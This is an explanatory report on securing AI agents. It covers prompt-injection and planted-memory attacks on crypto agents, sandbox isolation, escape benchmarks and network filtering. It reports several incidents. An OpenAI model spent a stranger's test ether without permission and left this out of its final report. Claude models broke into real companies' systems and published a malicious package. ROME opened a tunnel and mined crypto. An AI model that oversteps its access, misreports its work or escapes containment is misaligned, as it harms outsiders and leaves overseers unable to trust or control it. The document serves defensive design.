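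The cause remains uncertain. If the attacker manipulated Bankrbot, Bankr could have prevented the loss by refusing payment orders from Grok's replies. If the attacker had the keys, this would not have helped, because anyone with the keys can sign transactions without Bankr.

### False memories in ElizaOS agents

An attacker can also plant instructions that take effect long after the conversation in which the agent received them. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that trade crypto and talk to people on social networks. The paper reports that agents built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million. ElizaOS hides private keys from the model, which has to call a separate component, a plugin, to make a payment.

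The researchers first tried ordinary prompt injection. They connected an agent to X and to a wallet, then posted a reply asking it to send a small amount of ether to their address. The agent did so, first on a test network and then with real ether. They stopped this simple attack by marking text from X as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in that text.

Planted memories got around that defence. ElizaOS stores conversations from different users and apps in one database and gives the model past exchanges when handling new requests. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented history followed by a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked it on X to transfer ether, the false history led it to send the ether to the attacker's address. The experiment used a test network, so no real money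 moved.

The paper's notation helps explain why the attack outlasts the conversation. It describes everything the model sees at step *t* as

*cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)*

where *pₜ* is the user's prompt, *dₜ* is outside data such as a web page, *k* is fixed background knowledge and *hₜ* is the stored history. Ordinary prompt injection changes *pₜ* or *dₜ*, which new prompts and data can replace at the next step. Memory injection changes *hₜ*. The software adds new conversations to this history without removing the old ones, so the false entry is still there at later steps. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because the database survives. Until somebody finds and deletes the entry, it can affect other people who use the same agent.

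Genuine memories can help an attacker too. When the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate payment through another channel, none of the defensive instructions the researchers tried on X stopped a malicious request. Because the model's history contained a similar payment, it treated the new one as normal.

Patlan and colleagues built a simulated test with more than 150 crypto tasks and over 500 attacks, and ran its multi-step tasks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stronger models resisted ordinary prompt injection much better, and it almost never worked on Sonnet 3.7. Attacks that planted false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model tested. Telling agents to ask the user before making a payment was not a reliable defence, because some attacks planted a false memory that the user had already approved the action.

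The 55.1% figure applies only once a false memory is in place, because the researchers inserted the memories directly into the model's input. An attacker would first have to get one stored, so the whole attack would succeed less often. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included planted memories reduced the attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the test covered only 31 single-step tasks, with 121 attacks of the kind the model had been trained to resist. The result may not hold up against attackers who adapt, because they have beaten other defences that looked almost perfect in their original tests.

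Patlan and colleagues also suggest allowing payments only to approved addresses. This would block payments to an attacker's unapproved address regardless of what was in the agent's memory, but they consider it impractical for users who often pay new people. They prefer training models to understand their financial responsibilities, which is more flexible but leaves the decision about each payment to the model.

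In the Grok, ElizaOS and Lobstar Wilde cases, a tool that could pay anyone was enough to lose funds. The thefts from Grok's wallet and the ElizaOS agents didn't depend on a shell, since Grok wrote a public reply and the ElizaOS agents used plugins for messages and payments. Lobstar Wilde had broader access, including to files, but its mistake required only a balance check and a transfer.

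## What an agent can do beyond what it was given

In the cases above, a person or a service had connected a wallet to the agent, so removing the wallet would have prevented the loss. Removing it is not enough when an agent has a shell and a network connection, because the agent may find a credential that nobody gave it. One of OpenAI's models did this in June 2026 with a wallet on a test network. The word "permission" is too ambiguous to describe what went wrong there, because people use it to mean an instruction, a grant or simply the ability to do something.

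### Instructions, grants and effective permission

An instruction tells the agent what it may do. A grant is something a person deliberately provides, such as a tool, a credential or a network connection, along with any limits that software enforces. Effective permission is what the agent can do with everything it can reach, regardless of its instructions or grants.

The trading app's developer might instruct the agent to use only the test network, but give it a key that also works on the real network. The agent could then spend the $10,000, because the real network checks the key and never receives the instruction.

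Effective permission is hard to establish because no file lists it. A designer can estimate it by listing what is in the sandbox, adding whatever each item gives access to, and repeating until nothing new turns up. For instance, a repository token might open an old project containing a database password, which opens the database. This search ends quickly on a sealed machine, but it has no practical end with an open internet connection, because the agent can also use whatever strangers have left exposed. The agent can also create some things it wasn't given. For example, it can make an empty crypto wallet using only a random number, without anyone's consent.

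### The test wallet

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a task much like the one in the trading-app example. The Block identifies the model as a member of the GPT-5.6 Sol family. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the assignment from a report OpenAI published in October. The model had to update the app's trading calculator and database, and replace placeholder contract addresses with working deployments on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network.

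Deploying a contract costs a fee even on a test network, where the fee is paid in test ether. OpenAI allowed the model to deploy new contracts if it couldn't find suitable existing ones, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. But OpenAI didn't supply a funded wallet. It also didn't permit the model to spend funds it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model could have paid the fee legitimately with free test tokens, but it tried developer services that hand them out and failed to get any, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*.

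The model then tried public recovery phrases, which programming tools and tutorials include as samples so that developers can set up identical test accounts. It wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to common phrases and found one with enough test ether. It paid the fees from that account and finished the task.

The tokens had no market value, so at worst the account's holder had to request more. Headlines saying that the agent "robbed" a wallet or "stole crypto" wrongly suggest a financial loss.

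The model's recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether it had permission. Protos quotes it asking, "But using public known key/funds ethically?" and answering that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia's tokens were "valueless". This reasoning has some merit, since anyone could have emptied the account at any moment, and a human developer in a hurry might have done the same. But a public phrase shows only that many people can spend the funds, not who put them there or why, and the model went ahead without anyone's agreement. OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own estimate of the harm for the holder's consent.

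The incident is weak evidence that the model would take real money, because it justified its actions partly by the tokens being worthless. But taking real money would have been no harder technically. The same phrases work on the real network, so the main protection for a funded account there would have been the model's opinion of whether spending from it was acceptable.

The model's final report stated that the task was complete but left out whose account had paid. Engadget says the agent hid this from OpenAI, while Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent had justified the spending to itself and may have seen nothing left to explain. The published quotations don't show why the agent left it out. Either way, the run looked like a success within the rules. OpenAI found the spending 13 weeks later, on 25 September, when it audited earlier runs.

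OpenAI has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases. It also monitors all model activity and alerts security staff if a model goes online without permission, according to Grigera Naón. These measures reduce effective permission, but deploying to Sepolia requires some connection, so a model with none couldn't have finished the task as written. A test wallet with enough free tokens would have let the model finish and given it no reason to look for another wallet.

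The same thing can happen with other credentials. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a separate OpenAI case in which a model, asked a routine question about earnings in a California county, found an exposed API key and used it without authorisation. It failed to retrieve the figures and invented some. When OpenAI began publishing such reports in September, it warned that they describe individual instances and don't show how common the behaviour is, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

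### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's model had correct information that it was using a public network, while the models in a group of incidents at Anthropic had wrong information about their own access.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment, had left it connected to the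 internet.

The models were therefore instructed to attack, with no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Anthropic meant to give them access to a simulated network, but in effect they had permission to access any poorly protected system on the internet.

The three models behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose website had the same name. It broke in during four separate runs, took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
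- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used.
- **An internal research model** couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the system was real and had no connection with the exercise.

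Mythos 5 also tried to obtain money, although nobody had given it a wallet or payment card and nothing in the exercise was supposed to cost money. To register with the package site, it needed an email address, and it tried several ways of getting funds for a phone number so that it could open an email account. These all failed, and it then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

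Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. That description fits Mythos 5 fairly well, because it acted on false information, although Anthropic says the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since customers may find a misconfigured network less worrying than an unreliable model.

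Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems it could attack, but such a statement is not always enough. OpenAI describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the prompt named the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI's account still refers to 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involving another company's models. The agents could reach more systems than they were allowed to attack, so keeping to the permitted targets depended on their following the prompt.

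### ROME's tunnel and mining

The OpenAI and Anthropic models' actions were aimed at finishing their assignments, but an Alibaba-affiliated team reported behaviour in its ROME model that had no evident connection with the model's tasks.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, presents ROME as an open-source model for programming and other multi-step work. Part of its training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a sandbox, software scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

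During this work, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The traffic included probes of internal systems and patterns typical of crypto mining, the use of computing power to help maintain a blockchain in return for new coins. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred, they compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

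In one instance, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel begins as an outgoing connection but then allows access from outside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also diverted graphics processors that the team was using for training to crypto mining. *Let It Flow* says these behaviours were "not requested by the task prompts and were not required for task completion", and calls them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization".

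The published evidence for this is thin. The safety passage mentions logs and a statistical analysis but includes neither. It doesn't give the number of incidents, the amount mined, the address that received any coins or the tasks the agent was doing at the time. Readers therefore can't rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as that the agent installed a package with a hidden mining program, much as developers who installed the malicious Nx packages unknowingly ran code that stole credentials. The paper's statement that the agent was "proactively initiating" the relevant steps counts against this explanation, but an agent also initiates a step when it installs a package. The paper also uses the word "instrumental", which normally describes something useful for reaching a goal, without explaining what goal the mining served.

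*Let It Flow* says the agent's behaviour went outside "the intended sandbox", but it describes no flaw that the agent exploited to break out. A program with processors and an open connection can mine coins or open a tunnel using ordinary functions. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) nevertheless makes the episode sound like an escape. *Let It Flow* says elsewhere that the sandbox software restricts each sandbox's outgoing traffic, yet the agent could do more than the team had assumed. The traffic rules may have allowed the tunnel, the software may have failed to enforce them, or the team may have tightened them only afterwards.

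### Bad judgement or excessive permission

All of these could be seen as failures of judgement rather than of permissions. OpenAI never granted its model the test wallet, so it seems odd to say that the model had excessive permission. Human employees can also do far more than their employers intend. A bookkeeper who comes across a stranger's bank password could use it, and employers deal with this mainly by hiring people they trust. According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI took a similar view of its own case and said the main risk was the model's reasoning.

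SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, who says that a model's judgement "is not a containment control" and that authorisation belongs in the infrastructure. His company sells security products, but the Mythos 5 incident supports his argument. The model judged correctly that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but published it anyway because it mistakenly believed it wasn't on the real internet.

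Each diagnosis explains things that the other doesn't.

| What happened | What judgement explains | What permissions explain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model spent a stranger's test ether | It treated "probably harmless" as if it meant "allowed" | It could reach a network that accepted a publicly known key |
| The same model left the spending out of its report | It failed to mention something its user needed to know | Nothing, because limiting access doesn't make reports complete |
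| Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while the internal research model stopped | They responded differently to signs that the target was real | Nothing, because both could have continued |
| Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it took for simulated ones | It explained away good evidence that they were real | The machine had a connection that the prompt denied |
| ROME opened a tunnel and mined coins | Possibly something it learned in training, but the evidence is too thin to tell | The sandbox had processors and let the traffic out |

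The judgement diagnosis should distinguish a model that misses a harm from one that recognises the problem and acts anyway. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that the two need different safeguards. Accurate information about the network might have stopped Mythos 5, but it would have done little to stop OpenAI's model, which already knew that the account wasn't its own. That model needed training to treat missing permission as a reason to stop or ask.

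Telling these cases apart relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic says it treats cautiously. The reason a model gives may not be what produced its action. It is much easier to check whether a sandbox can reach a particular address.

The companies' remedies don't closely match the causes they identified. OpenAI blamed the model's reasoning but responded by restricting access and expanding monitoring. Anthropic blamed its test environment but also plans to train against the kind of persistence that Mythos 5 showed. The ROME team, alerted by its firewall, created training examples in which the agent avoids unsafe shortcuts. Combining these approaches is sensible. Restricting access works whatever the model's reasons, so it should come first when a mistake could do serious harm. Training matters most for what the agent can still do, including what it writes in its final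 report.

If effective permission includes every exposed password and badly protected server on the internet, almost every connected agent has excessive permission. Diagnosing the problem as excessive permission then doesn't help a designer choose between set-ups.

### Designing for credentials that nobody can list

Nobody can list every recovery phrase, API key and password lying in public. But a credential is useful only at a service that accepts it. If *C* is the set of credentials the agent could obtain and *S* is the set of services it can reach, then the permission it gets from credentials is

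*E = {(c, s) : c ∈ C, s ∈ S, and s accepts c}*

*E* contains every pair of a credential and a reachable service where that credential works. The designer can't list everything in *C*, but can often decide what is in *S*. An exposed key to a stranger's cloud account gives an agent no power over the account if the agent can't contact the cloud provider, directly or through another service. Limiting the agent to a short list of destinations also protects systems that need no credential, such as some of those that Anthropic's models attacked.

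This approach is not enough in the wallet case. Sepolia had to be in *S* because the task was to deploy contracts there, and the network accepts a key derived from a public phrase just as it accepts one the developer assigned. Code-hosting sites pose the same problem, since a stranger's leaked token works at the same site as the agent's own. For shared services like these, the designer also has to control whose account the agent uses. For example, a component outside the sandbox could forward only transactions from the assigned wallet. It would block transactions signed with any other key, including keys the designer doesn't know about, provided the agent has no other route to the network.

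Designers should also look for places where a task might get stuck. OpenAI's model lacked test tokens, and two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their simulated targets, so each model looked for a substitute. Least privilege can backfire if a designer grants less than the task requires, because the agent then has a reason to find the rest elsewhere. Before starting the trading app's agent, the developer should check that it can complete the deployment with the wallet and test tokens supplied. The instructions should say that the agent may use only those, and must stop and report if they aren't enough. These instructions don't enforce the limit, but they take almost no effort to write and tell the agent whether it may use anything else, which OpenAI's model decided for itself.

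The sandbox needs testing as well. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Gordon Rios of Magnitude, another specialist quoted by SC Media, complains more broadly that AI companies have spent far less time verifying what models can reach than making them more powerful. The trading app's developer could run an ordinary program inside the container and see whether it can contact an address that should be blocked. A failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, and the developer has to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

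A designer who considers only the owner's assets will underestimate the worst-case loss. The trading app's developer can protect the $10,000 by keeping its key off the machine, but this doesn't protect a stranger whose credentials are exposed or a company whose server the agent can break into. Outsiders like these have no say in how the developer sets up the sandbox, and may not notice the damage. When Anthropic published its account, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

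## What containers and virtual machines isolate

The trading app's developer runs the agent's container on a laptop that also holds other projects, saved passwords and personal files. Isolation should keep the agent's commands away from all of these. How well it does so depends mostly on how those commands reach the laptop's kernel. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data, and a bug in how the kernel handles that call can let the program take over the whole machine. *Security Model*, part of the documentation for Google's gVisor sandbox, describes exploits of such bugs as the most common kind.

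### Restricting a single process

The lightest method runs the agent's program directly on the ordinary system and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock limits which files a process can open. Any program the agent starts inherits the same limits. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses operating-system restrictions to confine agents on a user's own computer, as Ghosh (2026) notes in *Tracekit Box*, a paper presenting a sandbox for coding agents.

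The agent's programs still run directly on the kernel, so they usually lose little speed. Compatibility is a bigger problem, because a program fails if it needs a system call that the rules forbid. Nobody knows in advance which programs a coding agent will run, so developers tend to write loose rules. An attacker has to find a gap in the rules or a bug in a call they allow. gVisor's introduction to its security points out the weakness that the program can still make calls to the same kernel that enforces its limits.

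### Containers

Containers usually combine a private view of the system with restrictions like those above, but an attacker still needs only one suitable bug to escape, in the shared kernel or in the software that sets up the container. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that containers running untrusted code can endanger the host's kernel, and offers gVisor or small virtual machines as an extra layer of isolation.

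Developers accept this risk because containers run almost any Linux program and add very little overhead. *Goldilocks Isolation* measured a start-up time of 0.57 seconds for Docker, the best-known container software. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that containers performed best of the platforms it compared.

### gVisor

gVisor places a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the agent's commands and the real one. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When a command makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry carries it out with its own code. The Sentry can make only a small set of calls to the host's kernel, and by default it can't create network sockets there. A separate process manages the container's files. An attacker would therefore have to take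 over the Sentry and then defeat the Linux restrictions around it, which is why gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls it a two-layer sandbox.

In the same measurements, gVisor started in 0.68 seconds, only slightly slower than Docker, but it slows running programs more. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) reports high overheads for system calls and slower input and output. Coding agents make many system calls and read and write a lot of data when they install packages and run tests. gVisor also leaves out some specialised kernel features, so programs that depend on them won't work.

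### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a kernel bug gives an attacker control only of that machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which divides the real processor and memory between virtual machines, or in the software that imitates their hardware. Firecracker, built by Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps that software small. AWS says Firecracker imitates only a network device, a storage device and a keyboard with a single button for resetting the machine. Kata Containers runs each container inside its own small virtual machine, so developers can keep using their container tools.

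Reported startup times for these machines differ widely. AWS says Firecracker starts in less than 125 milliseconds on one of its servers. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera, measured 2.4 seconds for Firecracker and 1.9 seconds for Kata. Differences in hardware and configuration may explain much of the gap. Even 2.4 seconds hardly matters for an agent that works for several minutes, and an operator can start machines in advance and keep them idle.

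Experts don't fully agree that virtual machines isolate better than gVisor or containers. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata because the host still handles some system calls. The gVisor project says that gVisor never passes a program's calls straight through, and that the software around a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call. *A Fresh Look* found Kata no better than ordinary containers on a measure of how much host kernel code a platform uses. But that measure doesn't show how easily an attacker can reach the code. An agent's programs call the host's kernel directly from a container, while in a virtual machine they have to get past another kernel first.

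The extra barrier a virtual machine provides can have flaws too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a memory bug in a production virtual machine monitor, the software that runs virtual machines. The bug lets a malicious virtual machine write into the host's memory. The model couldn't use it to take over the host, although crashing the host would be easy.

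### WebAssembly for single tools

Developers can compile programs written in many languages into WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions provided by the runtime, the software that runs it. If the runtime provides no function for opening files, the program can't open any. Each function the developer supplies grants a specific permission, much like Hardy's capabilities. To reach anything outside the program, an attacker has to find a bug in the runtime or misuse a function it provides.

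Ordinary Linux programs have to be recompiled, and often adapted, to run as WebAssembly, so it is a poor replacement for a coding agent's shell. It suits a tool with one narrow job, such as converting the trading app's price files. *Mewz* (2024) combines WebAssembly with virtual machines by running a program in a unikernel, which contains only the operating-system parts the program needs.

### Settings that cancel isolation

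Developers often weaken a container on purpose because a tool needs extra permissions. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source agents built for penetration testing (authorised attacks). Nine could run in containers. The paper lists the extra permissions of eight of these, and at least five had one or more of the settings below.

| Setting | Why it weakens isolation | Agents with it, of the eight |
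|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | It switches off most of the container's restrictions and exposes the host's devices, including its disks | 2 |
| Access to the container manager | The manager usually has full power over the host, so a program that can give it orders has that power too | 3 |
| Sharing the host's network | The agent can reach services on the host that accept local requests without a password | 3 |
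| A shared host folder | The agent can read what is there and, if the folder is writable, change files that the host later runs | 3 |

These are minimum counts because the paper describes further cases outside the list. Some of the settings apply only to the container that runs the agent's control program, not to the one that runs its commands.

The researchers played the owner of a system that the agent had been told to attack. They left a useful-looking program with a hidden weakness where the agent would find it. In 176 of 180 runs across six models, the agent downloaded and ran the program, which gave the researchers control of the environment where the agent's commands ran. In the other four runs, the model refused to begin the penetration test.

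From there they reached the host with 10 of the 12 agents. Three of those 10 had no sandbox, so they escaped the containers of seven of the nine agents that had them. With one of the seven, they reached only the host's network and didn't take full control. All the agents that used containers ran their commands with administrator rights inside them.

Penetration testing needs unusual permissions, such as sending custom-built network packets, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary coding agents. The researchers also work for Cracken, which sells a competing security product. But they turned on every optional sandbox and safeguard the agents offered, and some of the settings were only for convenience. Pasquini and colleagues propose putting the few tools that need special permissions in a separate container, where the model can use them only through a narrow interface.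 The trading app's agent doesn't need any of these permissions.

A careless setting can also undermine a virtual machine. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that ran in a virtual machine on the user's Mac, could read files across the whole computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that these included login keys and cloud credentials. The agent used a kernel flaw to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine, then reached the Mac's files through a writable shared folder. It didn't have to break the hypervisor, because the configuration already shared the Mac's file system with the virtual machine.

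According to Techzine, Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, and Anthropic classified the report as "informative" without releasing a specific patch. The latest version of Cowork avoids this route by running in the cloud by default. Sharing a smaller folder would also have protected most of the Mac's files, even with the kernel flaw unpatched.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios that test whether a model can break out of a container (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). The researchers deliberately put a known weakness in each scenario. Eight scenarios involve the software that runs containers, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, a system that manages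 containers across many machines.

In one test, researchers gave a model a shell inside a container and told it to escape and read a file outside, without saying which weakness to use. To keep the test safe, they ran each container inside a virtual machine and put the file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escaped the container would find the file but would still be inside the virtual machine, isolated from the computer running the test.

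Each model had five attempts at each scenario. The strongest models in the original test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about half of their attempts overall, usually by exploiting simple configuration mistakes like those in the table above. On medium-difficulty scenarios, both succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved any of the hardest scenarios, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an experienced security professional one to two hours. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, and success rates rose when models had a larger reasoning budget.

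Those limits lasted about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had become unresponsive after the model's own actions. GPT-5.5 and two other new models each failed about 30 attempts. All four had 40 times the original models' budget, so the improvement doesn't come only from better models.

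The benchmark shows that a developer can't rely on an agent overlooking a known mistake. It doesn't measure how often agents escape from well-maintained containers, because every scenario had a weakness and nobody was watching for attacks, and it doesn't test escapes from virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues recommend configuring containers carefully and installing updates promptly. They also cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

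### What isolation cannot stop

None of these methods would protect the trading app's $10,000 if the developer left the real wallet key in a sandbox with open internet access. In a correctly configured Firecracker machine, the virtual network device would carry a signed transfer to a stranger like any other traffic. gVisor wouldn't stop the transfer either, since programs inside it can make network connections much as they can in an ordinary container. A WebAssembly tool could also make the transfer if the runtime let it use the key and the network.

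While developing SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. In two of them, the model ignored the planted weakness and logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with a default credential that the researchers had left active. The container had a network connection and the credential was valid, so the model didn't need to break the container's isolation.

The trading app's agent has to reach the test network, so the developer can filter its connection but not remove it. Ghosh's system gives the virtual machine no network device and makes every connection go through a checkpoint on the host. Ghosh warns that it "does not judge what an allowed host is sent". If the checkpoint allows a service that submits transactions to the real network, a signed transfer can go through it.

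TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that the Hugging Face breach shows a poorly built sandbox more than a remarkable escape. It recommends a taxonomy that scores seven layers separately, including isolation, network and credentials, and says no single product covers all of them well. Separate scores would at least stop a vendor from presenting strong isolation as protection for a wallet, though most of the product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

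The argument for putting host isolation first is that the other protections depend on a secure host. An agent that takes over the host could switch off a network filter running there, read stored credentials and delete logs. Ghosh's guarantees likewise hold only if the host is trustworthy. Many agent products don't clearly separate their controls from the agent. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested enforced file access restrictions at the same privilege level they used to process input. Seven of the agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined had rules about permitted commands or targets. The researchers got around all of them because the rules checked the model's requests but not what the compromised environment then did.

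For the trading app, a small virtual machine is worth the few seconds it takes to start, provided the developer gives it a copy of the project and doesn't share the home folder. The developer should also inspect the agent's changes before running the app outside the virtual machine, because any malicious code the agent has added would then run on the laptop with the developer's own permissions.

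## Restricting the sandbox's network connections

The trading app's developer can reduce the connections the agent needs by preparing libraries and documentation in advance. The sandbox can then permit fewer connections, which limits where a stolen key or a signed transfer can be sent.

### From no network to open access

The strictest choice is a sandbox with no network access. The agent can still use a model that runs on a company's servers, because the runtime can stay outside the sandbox, contact the model and pass only commands and their output across the boundary. Even this setting needs testing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since patched, in which programs in the sandbox could make outside requests when a developer had allowed no domains.

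A disconnected sandbox can build and test the app only if the developer has already installed everything it needs, including libraries. AWS's code interpreter for agents contains more than 270 third-party libraries, according to the security company BeyondTrust (2026). BeyondTrust considers them a danger because an attacker who compromised one could run code inside the sandbox. However, that code can't send anything out if the sandbox has no connection at all.

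A looser option is to refuse connections by default and permit only the destinations on an allowlist. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends this for agents on Kubernetes, with a list of outside sites that typically contains only the model provider. NVIDIA suggests asking the user about each unlisted destination, with a company-wide blocklist that the user cannot override.

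Some tasks need to reach more sites than anyone can list. For these, Podala Narasimha would require human approval and send the traffic through an inspecting proxy, which decrypts and reads each request. Open access, the loosest option, doesn't limit where data can go.

### One request through a filtering proxy

Suppose the agent decides to install a charting library. In Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic, the only way out is a channel to a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. Docker also runs a proxy on the host for each of its sandboxes. With a proxy like these, the request goes through the following steps:

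1. The installer can't contact the library's registry directly, so it gives the proxy the registry's name and asks for a connection.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. The decision happens here, before anything has left the machine.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the registry's numerical address, connects to it and passes encrypted data back and forth without reading it.
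4. If the name isn't on the list, the proxy refuses. Anthropic says that Claude Code then notifies the user, who can deny the request, allow it once or add the site permanently.

The comparison happens outside the sandbox, so no command the agent runs inside it can change the result unless the developer has left the proxy's settings in a folder the agent can edit. But Anthropic points out that the proxy relies on the name supplied by the program in the sandbox. Anthropic and Docker both warn that a program can sometimes use an allowed name to disguise a connection to a different site.

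An inspecting proxy makes this harder. The developer configures the programs in the sandbox to accept the proxy as if it were the destination. The proxy can then decrypt a request, check its full address and contents, re-encrypt it and send it on. AWS (2025) announced a preview of a proxy that guards against false destination names and can filter requests by details in their headers. AWS notes that filtering by domain name needs no decryption, because the name is sent in readable form at the start of the connection.

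A proxy that inspects traffic handles every password and token in readable form, so it becomes a valuable target, and some programs refuse to connect through it. But it can enforce rules about what the agent does at a site and add a secret to a request so that the agent never holds the secret.

### Why the allowlist contains names

Traditional firewall rules use numerical IP addresses. They work well for a company's own database, which may keep the same address for years, but badly for most outside services, which programs find by name. As Podala Narasimha explains, the addresses behind those names change. A rule that permits a package registry may start blocking it after the registry moves some of its traffic to other machines.

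A rule based on IP addresses can also allow too much, which is more dangerous than blocking too much. Large hosting networks serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so a rule that lets the agent reach the registry may also let it reach someone else's site. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends rules based on domain names, such as those in Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes.

### What an allowed domain lets through

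A proxy that checks only domain names can't distinguish the developer's repository from an attacker's on the same site. If the trading app's repository is on GitHub, the developer has to allow GitHub, where anyone can open an account and receive uploads. The Nx malware published the data it stole on GitHub, and Anthropic and Docker both give GitHub as an example of a domain that can be used to send data out.

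AWS advises allowing the specific endpoints an agent needs instead of broad categories of site. This works well when a service gives each customer a separate hostname. When all customers share one, the developer needs a proxy that inspects requests and allows only those for the trading app's repository. Even then, some GitHub functions require the repository's name only in the body of the request, so a rule that checks only web addresses can't restrict them to that repository.

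Another solution is to keep the repository off the list. The agent can save its changes inside the sandbox, and the developer can inspect them and upload them from outside. This takes a few minutes of the developer's time but removes the need for a repository token in the sandbox.

### Name lookups in AWS's code interpreter

Before a program can connect to a named site, it has to look up the site's address using the domain name system (DNS). Developers who block connections sometimes leave these lookups working, as AWS did in Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents.

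The service runs in Firecracker virtual machines, which BeyondTrust praised for their strong isolation. However, BeyondTrust's researchers found that code could still look up public domain names in Sandbox mode, a network setting that AWS originally advertised as providing "complete isolation with no external access". A lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, so code can use lookups to send data out and receive instructions.

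Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a data file for an agent to process. They gained control of the interpreter and read files from the account's cloud storage while the environment still reported having no network access.

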